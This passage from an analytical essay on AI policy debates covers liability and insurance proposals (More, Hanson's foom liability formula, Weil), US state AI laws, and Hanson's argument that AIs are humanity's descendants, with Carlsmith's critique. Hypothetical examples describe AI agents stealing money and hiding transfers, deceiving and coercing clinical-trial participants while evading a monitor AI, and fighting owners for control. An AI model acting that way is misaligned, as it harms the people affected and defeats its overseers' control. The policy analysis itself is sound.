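Instead of a moratorium, More proposed making the people who build and use AI pay for the damage it does. Hanson designed a version of this for the early signs of foom. Under both proposals, a company can go ahead without asking permission, but it knows that a court may later order it to pay damages.

### More's measures and his distrust of agencies

In his reply to Wood, More quoted the measures he had proposed in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He wanted to hold creators and users of AI accountable under existing liability law, including product recalls, and under contract and property law, "clarified as needed". Insurance and other compensation schemes would deal with accidents.

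Suppose a company sells an AI agent that wrongly deletes hospital records. A hospital can sue for breach of contract if the company promised that the agent was safe to use on its records. A patient who gets the wrong treatment as a result has no contract with the company, and would sue under tort law, which covers most other civil wrongs. A recall would take the agent out of every hospital before it did more damage. A recall is the closest of More's measures to a pause, but it applies only to one product with a known fault.

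Much of this law already applies to AI. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort liability applies unless a law says otherwise, and that no American law exempts software in general. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

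But developers argue that state product-liability laws don't cover their models, and courts are unsure whether a model is a product at all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The institute, which organised the pause letter, now also promotes a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), under which states would define the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Several companies in the chain from developer to seller could each be liable for the full damages. More and the institute therefore want fairly similar things from the courts, but they disagree about what should happen before any harm occurs.

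Max More thought that a central Department of AI would almost always regulate harmfully, as he believed the American nuclear regulator had. He cited the incentives of agencies and the likelihood of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. He recommended the work of the economist Gordon Tullock, which he called vital and too little known.

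Tullock helped found public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. In 1967 he argued that a monopoly granted by government costs society more than the higher prices, because companies also spend resources competing for it. If a licence is worth $1 billion and five companies have an equal chance of getting it, each could rationally spend up to $200 million on lobbyists and lawyers, so together they could use up the licence's whole value.

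Capture is a serious danger in AI, where companies know far more about their systems than officials do. But it also threatens More's alternative, because companies can lobby legislators to limit their liability. American nuclear companies obtained such a limit in 1957.

### Hanson's "Foom Liability"

In *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023), Hanson worked out how his idea of extending liability law would apply to the most extreme case, foom. He didn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own, so he looked for a rule that would help a lot if foom is likely and do little harm if it isn't.

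Hanson thinks that because foom requires so many things to go wrong together, there should be many near misses for every full catastrophe. An AI might try and fail to hide its plans or take control from its owners, or it might take control but lack the broad abilities needed to threaten humanity. If owners have to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they will work hard to prevent them. Much of that work should also make a full catastrophe less likely.

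The liability would be strict. Drivers normally pay for an accident only if they were careless, but people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger pay for any harm it does, however careful they were. The law does this with unfamiliar activities because it is hard to judge how much care is enough, and Hanson thinks this is true of foom as well. The damages would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

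- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It worked on a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Hanson did not set values for M and F. Suppose legislators set M at $1 million and F at 3. An AI agent that runs many parts of a company's business then steals $9 million from other firms and hides the transfers from its owner. Four conditions contributed: the AI acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people and stole from outsiders. The owner owes ($9 million + $1 million) × 3⁴, or $810 million.

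| Conditions that contributed | Multiplier | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 9 | $90 million |
| 4 | 81 | $810 million |
| 6 | 729 | $7.3 billion |
| 8 | 6,561 | $65.6 billion |

The fixed sum M matters when an AI fights its owners and loses without hurting anyone else. H may then be close to zero, but the owners still have to pay for the near miss. In June 2024 Hanson added that the victims should not get all the extra money, and that much of it should go to a more diffuse recipient. This is sensible, because a firm that could collect $810 million for a $9 million theft would have little reason to prevent it.

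Since these sums could exceed what an owner has, Hanson would require people at substantial risk of liability to buy insurance, to prove that they could pay. This is one of the few proposals in the dispute that have appealed to both him and Yudkowsky, who responded that if the rule were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the formula fairly arbitrary in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. It gives every condition equal weight, and many are matters of degree, so a court would have to decide what to do with an AI that was only somewhat self-improving. Hanson had told him that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expected a lot of discretion to remain. The example supports him, since the damages would triple to $2.4 billion if a jury also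 found that the owner had monitored the agent negligently.

Commercial AI agents now meet two of the conditions in ordinary use, because they act as agents and do a wide range of tasks. With F at 3, their routine mistakes could cost nine times as much as similar mistakes by simpler software. A lower F would avoid this but weaken the deterrent. At 1.1, even an accident that met all eight conditions would only slightly more than double the damages. Choosing F therefore brings back the disagreement about risk that Hanson wanted to avoid, though people may find it easier to bargain over a number than over a ban.

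### Harms too large for a court

Weil's category of "practically non-compensable" harms includes human extinction, since nobody could sue afterward. It also includes disasters that stop the courts from working, and damage so large that the company goes bankrupt and most victims get nothing. A company wouldn't pay full compensation for any of these, so the threat of ordinary damages does too little to prevent them.

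Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion, not counting future generations. The gamble is bad for humanity but looks good to the company, which can't lose more than it has.

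Like Hanson, Weil would make companies pay for near misses, but he would base the payment on the size of the risk they took. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

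This charges the company for the whole risk only if such a lawsuit is certain to follow. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss, the company's expected punitive damages when it decided to use the system would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, so the rarer near misses are, the more likely the penalty is to be too large to collect. He accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely.

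The proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in an AI case. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages far exceed the compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times as large. Weil says state courts could change the malice requirement, but he prefers that legislators set the rules in advance, because companies respond to the liability they expect.

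A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier. By the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and experts can explain how much worse it might have been. He also thinks liability has a large advantage over detailed rules because the government needn't know how to make an AI safe. The companies would have to work that out, and he would want a company that saw a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to wait six months for better tools. The pause letter's signatories also asked for six months, but under liability each company would decide for itself whether to wait.

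Liability could also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since anyone who later sues could use an internal report that describes a risk. And it wouldn't cover some indirect contributions to harm. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and one of OpenAI's systems then causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil told Filan that no policy short of an outright ban would help if a system looked safe to everyone and then killed them.

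This last case is close to what Yudkowsky expects. An AI that can judge when it will win has no reason to attempt a takeover before then, so it might cause no near misses. Weaker systems might still cause some, if they come first and fail in similar ways. Liability is therefore much more useful if progress is gradual, as Hanson expects, than if one system suddenly leaps ahead.

### What insurers will cover

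Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for a risk before anything went wrong. Weil also likes it because it gives a say to someone more cautious than the developer. Even an executive who dismisses the risk of extinction would have to persuade an insurer that the system was safe enough, or persuade investors to set aside enough money to cover the damages.

Insurers can't currently offer nearly as much cover as this would need. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for separate AI liability policies. The owner in the example of Hanson's formula would owe more than sixteen times the highest limit. OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require, according to a 2025 Financial Times report cited by EconoFact, and some AI companies have considered using investors' money instead. Insurers lack the reliable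 data on large AI losses that they would need to predict future ones.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing insurance to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. But in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers now explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while a third group might fall under older policies written without AI in mind. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, several large insurers have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and one of them, WR Berkley, proposed excluding any claim that results from any use of AI.

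Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thought that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but that they could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the private market's limit higher, in the low tens of billions of dollars, but describes larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as nearly uninsurable.

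The policy's effect therefore depends largely on how much cover is compulsory. If every developer of an advanced model needed $100 billion of cover, only a company rich enough to insure itself could continue, and for everyone else the rule would work as a moratorium. If $50 million were enough, developers could carry on as before, and the insurance would do almost nothing about a catastrophe. Weil suggests raising the requirement as models become more dangerous. Someone, most obviously a government agency, would have to measure the danger and set the amount.

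Governments could also cover the largest losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States limits the liability of nuclear operators to the most insurance the industry can get. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from this example that once claims exceed private capacity, only governments can reliably compensate everyone. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. Weil argues that such a limit makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it relieves developers of responsibility for the disasters he most wants them to prevent.

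### Perry Metzger and the Alliance for the Future

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and another Extropian veteran, took the argument to legislators. He started the Extropians' mailing list, as More confirmed in a message to it in May 2001. More remembered him as an "incredibly prolific" poster who eventually stopped posting completely. CryptoCoinsNews quotes Metzger describing himself as, among other things, a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist".

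Metzger chairs the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that opposes what it calls the "escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a younger movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

In its early 2024 manifesto, the Alliance for the Future opposed new agencies and licensing schemes that lock out competitors, much as More had. It described AI as a set of statistical methods that nearly every company would eventually use, so that regulating AI would be like regulating statistics. It wanted governments to ban harmful acts such as fraud and identity theft, whatever tools the criminals use. If someone runs a scam by email, the police go after the scammer, not the inventor of email.

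This differs from what More and Hanson proposed. More wanted to hold creators accountable as well as users, and Hanson would make owners pay even if they had been careful. The comparison with email works when a person decides to misuse an AI, but much less well when an AI agent steals money without being told to, because there is no scammer to punish. The research group LawAI would go further than the Alliance even for deliberate misuse. It recommends that Congress make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and some other catastrophic crimes committed with their models.

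The main fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), developers of powerful models would have had to take precautions against critical harms, and a new state body would have overseen them. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Alliance and Metzger among the bill's opponents. Brian Chau, then the Alliance's executive director, signed an *Open Letter* asking the governor to veto it.

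Other free-market groups gave detailed objections in a joint letter that June, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). They complained that the bill combined the precautionary principle with liability, because developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse a model, and could face civil and criminal liability for things beyond their control. They also feared that compliance costs would discourage startups, and that developers would stop releasing advanced models for anyone to download and modify.

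The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The signatories pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a rival could train a similar model six months later for less than $100 million and avoid the rules. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it fits poorly with the fear of regulatory capture. The leading companies would not ask for a law that burdens them and spares those catching up, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

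Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and an opponent of the bill celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. The objection to making developers liable for other people's misuse would also apply to some of the liability laws that critics of a pause had proposed instead.

### State laws and a suit to stop development

The state laws that followed mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois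 law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these requirements amounts to a pause or to the central department that More feared. They are closer to what *Radical Optionality* recommends, which is that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the knowledge and authority to regulate well later. They don't replace liability either. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to come under the law.

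Still, the reports and audits could make liability work better. Hanson's and Weil's proposals both need courts to learn about near misses, which companies would rather keep quiet. Insurers also need records of past failures to set their prices. More's own rules call for monitoring after release, so he could accept much of this, though he would want to know what the paperwork costs smaller companies as they grow.

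A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 goes much further. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

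The nonprofits are using existing law, as More recommended, to seek the kind of halt he opposed. Asking the court to act beforehand also avoids the problem that nobody can sue after extinction. But a judge would have to decide whether a danger that has not yet materialised is serious enough to stop an industry, without the evidence from a particular failure that Weil expects to help juries.

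## Hanson's claim that AIs are descendants, 2023 to 2024

Even if courts and insurers keep AI companies careful, AIs may eventually run the world with values unlike ours. Robin Hanson expects this but doesn't think it is a good reason to stop building them. Between April and August 2023, he argued that people fear AIs largely because they seem foreign, that our human descendants would have become just as strange anyway, and that AIs are our descendants too.

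Hanson's case that humans will survive alongside AIs rests mostly on trade and law. His arguments about descendants are mostly about a separate question, whether it would be acceptable for AIs to replace humans. The two are easy to confuse, but someone could be confident that AIs will leave people alone and still think human extinction would be a horror, or could expect humans to die out and not mind.

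### The "othering" charge

In the spring of 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, hoping to find out why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (Hanson, 2023) mentions a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock of catastrophes that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 3.9 per cent, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard that the study also covered nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, and that AI was the only subject on which long discussion had failed to close the gap.

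His explanation is that people differ in how strongly they side with humans against AIs, which he calls "othering" the AIs. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who favour their own race, sex or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to see each group as more uniform than it is.
2. People who worry about AI show the same pattern. They expect AIs to be more selfish, deceptive and united than other people do, and they believe in a human core that will keep our own descendants recognisable.
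3. Humans evolved this wariness for dealing with rival groups that already existed, so it is a poor guide to minds that nobody has built yet.
4. Therefore much of the fear of AI is misplaced partiality, and people should discount it.

Hanson's evidence is that these opinions tend to go together, which he thinks would be puzzling if partiality didn't link them. A simpler explanation is that anyone who thinks AI training produces alien minds has good reason to expect those minds to deceive people and care little about them, whatever they feel about outsiders. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. The forecasting study also fits his theory badly. AI experts presumably find AI less foreign than superforecasters do, yet their estimate was ten times as high, though worried people may be more likely to become AI experts.

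Hanson adds that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of unusual ways of thinking, but doesn't obviously make him wrong. That is fair, and it applies equally to people whose fear of AI began as an instinct. The origins of these beliefs are a reason to check them, and checking either view requires evidence about AIs.

### Human descendants with alien values

Hanson had compared AIs to future generations long before ChatGPT. In a comment that a LessWrong member later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he replaced the references to machines in Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's warning about machines that surpass humans with "descendants". He thought the warning worked just as well that way. He called people who would hold back progress until they could fix their descendants' values "value totalitarians", though he admitted their approach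 deserved consideration.

In April 2023 he made the argument again on his blog:

1. Human culture is very flexible.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track changes in technology and the economy.
3. In the next century or so, technological and economic change will probably speed up more than fiftyfold.
4. Therefore our descendants will probably soon have very different values from ours, even if nobody builds AI.
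5. People who would stop AI until its values are sure to match ours should, to be consistent, stop the other changes too, and progress would end.

At fifty times today's pace, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years. Someone who was thirty when the speed-up began would, at fifty, live among people who were richer, more powerful, and as distant from the culture of that person's youth as we are from the eleventh century.

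In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book on ems, the economist Bryan Caplan, who had read a lot of old fiction, wrote that Hanson exaggerated how much people had changed. It is hard to say who is right because there is no unit for measuring changes in values.

The third premise has a more serious problem. The comparison is supposed to hold without AI, but Hanson thinks AI or ems are the most likely cause of the speed-up. In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that his predicted pause in innovation will begin after a little more than half a century's worth of progress and last a few centuries, unless digital minds arrive first. If so, change would probably not accelerate fiftyfold in a future without AI. Hanson can still point to genetic engineering and other ways of altering people, but he has much less reason to expect alien human descendants soon.

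Human values may also vary less than the values of possible machines. Someone replied to the 2012 comment that generations have disagreed about which god to worship or which enemies to kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz records Hanson discussing this with Katja Grace, who studies AI risk. She worried about AIs that "just want to make profit", and he answered that people already want profit. But Grace was worried about minds that want only profit, and people who want profit nearly always want other things, such as friends and children.

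### AIs as "mind children"

In August 2023 Hanson went further, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023):

1. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones, and that are wary of rivals living at the same time.
2. Whatever shapes the behaviour of you and your descendants counts as your "genes". For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture.
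3. People are giving AIs human culture, including laughter, friendship, markets and law, and AIs will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help build.
4. Therefore future AIs are "literally our descendants", and fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

He illustrates this with an imaginary argument that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth, because space is so large that its settlers would eventually dominate and might kill everyone back home. Hanson thinks it is a mistake to take sides before both places have populations. Once they do, each may reasonably favour its own, but until then people have no general evolutionary reason to prefer descendants on Earth to descendants in space. He sees AIs as descendants who will settle the space of possible minds.

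Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, this exception may cover almost everyone. Space settlers have human parents, but a few companies decide what an AI learns, and most families contribute at most a little text. Hanson's answer also doesn't rule out the settlers killing everyone on Earth.

Hanson credits the idea of mind children to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and to Hans Moravec, a roboticist the early Extropians admired. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would replace humans. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, quotes his prediction of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

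The idea still has followers in the AI industry. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host telling his dinner guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could now upload their minds. An upload would copy one particular person, so it would have a much stronger claim to be that person's heir than an AI trained on everybody's writing.

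### What counts as a descendant

Some critics called the word "descendant" a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replies that it is a technical term in the general theory of selection. If a thing tends to cause similar things that have the same tendency, those are its descendants. By this definition, if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, the moving pebbles are descendants. So are computer viruses, and novels that lead other people to write similar novels.

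A definition this broad can't show that people should welcome AIs, because it covers many things that nobody would welcome. Hanson therefore adds that the descendants most worth helping are those that inherit more from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs do well on all four criteria. But an AI that killed people's children would fail the one about harm, so he has to assume that AIs will be fairly safe before he can recommend helping them.

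Some evidence supports his premise that AIs will inherit from other AIs. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) reports that language models have passed behavioural traits to new models they were training, through hidden signals in the data, even after instructions not to pass on a particular trait. If nobody controls this inheritance, it could spread bad traits as easily as friendship and laughter.

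In April 2024 a blogger on memetics, the study of culture as something that evolves, accused Hanson of confusing two kinds of inheritance. According to *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), AIs will probably inherit human memes, the pieces of culture that spread from mind to mind, but no human DNA unless people go to considerable trouble to preserve it. Memes and DNA can compete, as when a monastery passes its rule to new recruits for centuries while the monks have no children. The blogger similarly attributes falling birth rates to people spending resources on learning and spreading culture instead of raising children. If AIs replaced humans, human culture might flourish while the human genetic line ended. People who resisted would be protecting that line, so they wouldn't be making an evolutionary mistake.

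The objection succeeds against Hanson's claim that selection clearly favours welcoming AIs. Even if only culture counts, his argument has a gap. Selection spreads a habit when people who have it leave more copies of it than others do. An AI trained on the world's public writing inherits from people who opposed AI as well as those who welcomed it, so a welcoming attitude needn't spread any faster.

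What selection favours also doesn't determine what people should value. Selection would favour a doctor who secretly fathered hundreds of children at a fertility clinic, but hardly anyone thinks doctors should do this. Hanson comes closest to an answer in *On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021), where he argues that evolved creatures will mainly value reproduction unless a strong, civilisation-wide government stops evolution. This is a forecast of which values will become common, and it gives people who care about something else no reason to change their minds. One of Hanson's readers similarly argued that people love particular humans and humanity in general, but rarely care about descendants as such.

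Evolution may be the wrong model for AI development. *The Selfish Machine* answers Dan Hendrycks, who fears that natural selection will give AIs selfish drives, by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. This makes selfish drives less of a worry, but it also weakens Hanson's case for leaving AIs free to change. Breeders choose which traits to pass on, and people who ask for alignment want AI developers to make that choice carefully.

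### Carlsmith's reply

In January 2024 Joe Carlsmith answered Hanson's charge, which by then included the words "hate" and "intolerance", in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* He reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, their greater fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

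Carlsmith concedes that Hanson is right to be uneasy about controlling the values of future minds, and thinks people who worry about AI pay too little attention to this. He fears that humanity will treat digital minds horribly. He also finds it important and uncomfortable that human values might drift a long way even without AI. But he denies that the worriers are prejudiced against silicon, since people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. He also argues that some differences justify fear, as when someone who likes murder gains power.

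The main disagreement is over the second step. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values from the fact that companies will train them for human jobs, since a system can do a job well for many reasons. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law will still restrain AIs once they have most of the physical power. Future humans might also change greatly, but Carlsmith sees no comparable reason to expect them to kill everybody.

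One of Carlsmith's readers thought he had missed part of the charge, that people imagine AIs as a single team. The reader argued that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a side. If AIs don't either, an AI that plans a revolt risks exposure each time it tells another AI. Another reader replied that even if AIs don't unite, the result for humans might be much the same unless many of them are reliably aligned.

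Carlsmith's best argument responds to Hanson's question about whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad that nobody replaced it with a different one, even a creature that wants to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after careful reflection. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case protecting it forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with changes in values. On his view, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and we might be equally horrified by our descendants. If so, the natural conclusion is that people should try harder to influence the future.

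Carlsmith argues that people can shape future values without freezing today's, because they can leave room for changes they would approve of on reflection. He also argues that creating one kind of mind instead of another isn't brainwashing, since the mind that never existed has lost nothing. He admits that current AI training is a harder case, because developers reshape a system that already exists.

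### Survival and acceptable replacement

The arguments give very different amounts of support to the two claims.

| Argument | Humans will survive | Replacement would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Othering | Slight support, if prejudice has inflated estimates of the danger | Some support, if partiality is the only objection to replacement |
| Unaligned human descendants | None | Supports only the claim that AIs would be no worse than future humans |
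| Mind children | None, unless AIs inherit a reluctance to kill people | Strongest support, if cultural inheritance is what matters |

Hanson wrote in May 2023 that AIs might eventually displace humans "either peacefully or via violent revolutions", and that human descendants might also take property and even lives from older generations. *AI is Acceleration* (Hanson, 2026) repeats the forecast that AI descendants will win conflicts with their human ancestors. He thinks people could prevent this only by acquiring unprecedented powers over their descendants.

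When one human generation succeeds another, however, the old usually leave living children. If AIs replaced humans, there would be no more human children, and most parents would see a great difference, even if the AIs shared human traits such as humor. Hanson's arguments are therefore a poor reply to the extinction statement. Anyone who rejects a pause on these grounds must either accept replacement or have a separate reason to think that humans will survive.

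Hanson does set some limit on what he would accept. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says people should let AIs change their values roughly as much as humans would have changed without them. Nobody knows how much that is, and it may not be very much if innovation would stop without AIs. The notes to a later interview with Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, describe a different test, whether a successor has the adaptive capacities that Hanson thinks our civilisation is losing. But a culture could spread very successfully without containing anything that people now care about.

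A future in which AIs have replaced humanity might not contain anyone who feels anything. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind to make them persons. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute. Hanson himself writes in *AI is Acceleration* that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. If the AIs that replaced us had no experiences, they might preserve human music and laws, but nobody would be left to enjoy them.

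## Past technology scares as evidence against AI doom, 2023 to 2024

Hanson and More also argued from history. People have often predicted that a new technology, or economic growth itself, would end in disaster, and many of the best-known predictions failed. Catastrophism is the charge that a warning treats the worst imaginable outcome as the expected one. As an argument against AI doom it has three steps:

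1. Past alarms mostly proved false, and some did harm by blocking progress.
2. AI doom is another alarm of the same kind.
3. Therefore people should heavily discount it.

More made this argument in April 2023, in his first essay against the pause letter. According to Cannon, More said that people have predicted global disasters for centuries, from volcanoes and earthquakes to overpopulation and climate, and have consistently been wrong. He thought that people like to fantasise about the apocalypse, which sells books and films, and that anyone who predicts one should have to produce strong evidence. In *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*, published in December 2024, More complained of "yet another invented existential threat". The essay is an imaginary phone call to his younger self, who asks whether AI will destroy humanity. More answers "Nah", at least for current systems and any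 plausible extensions of them. He also says that AI is not very good at mathematics, a claim that was out of date within two years.

In March 2023 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that bursts of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear that machines would soon take over all human labour. In April he added on the same blog that fifty years earlier the public had seen a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and "basically voted no", and that something similar had since happened to the genetic engineering of humans. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them, and that progress survived partly because they didn't. He considered it dangerous that ChatGPT had given people an unusually clear view of the future.

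### Automation

American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933, and some people blamed machines as well as the Depression. The fear returned in 1964, when a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution", which warned that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between work and income, and asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs, not work. The government did little to slow automation. Unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and the number of Americans in work rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 161 million in 2024.

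Hanson is right about total employment, but the fears of particular workers often came true. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 lists warnings that people now cite as foolish, including the claim that machines would put textile workers out of work. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because engines could do almost everything that people had kept the animals for. People, by contrast, found other work because each new machine did only part of what a person can do. The record of past technologies therefore can't show what would happen with a machine that did nearly everything a person can do.

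### Nuclear power

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The worst accident so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within a few months. United Nations agencies and the affected governments later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation, and some other estimates are several times higher. The 1957 estimate of deaths was therefore about right. But burning coal also kills people, and opponents of nuclear power seldom compared the two.

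European studies estimate that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant supplies that electricity instead, nearly 200 more people die each year.

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s. If coal had replaced 100 large reactors, almost 20,000 more people would have died each year. The true figure is lower, since some of the power was never needed and cleaner sources supplied some of the rest, but the safety policy still did very great harm. Precaution also did harm after the Fukushima accident in 2011. More than 2,000 people, most of them old, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, while the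 Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation.

More blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over American reactor safety in 1975. Stricter rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, high interest rates made reactors hard to finance, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hanson's claim that regulation has held nuclear power back for seventy years can't be quite right either, because there were no commercial reactors in 1953, and American utilities ordered them in large numbers in the late 1960s.

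The public did not always vote against nuclear power. In 1976 voters in seven American states, including California, rejected measures to restrict it, but in 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against opening a finished plant.

The death toll is also low partly because fear led people to take precautions, which can make a warning look like a false alarm afterwards. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but little radiation escaped because the reactor stood inside a strong containment building. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building.

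### Population

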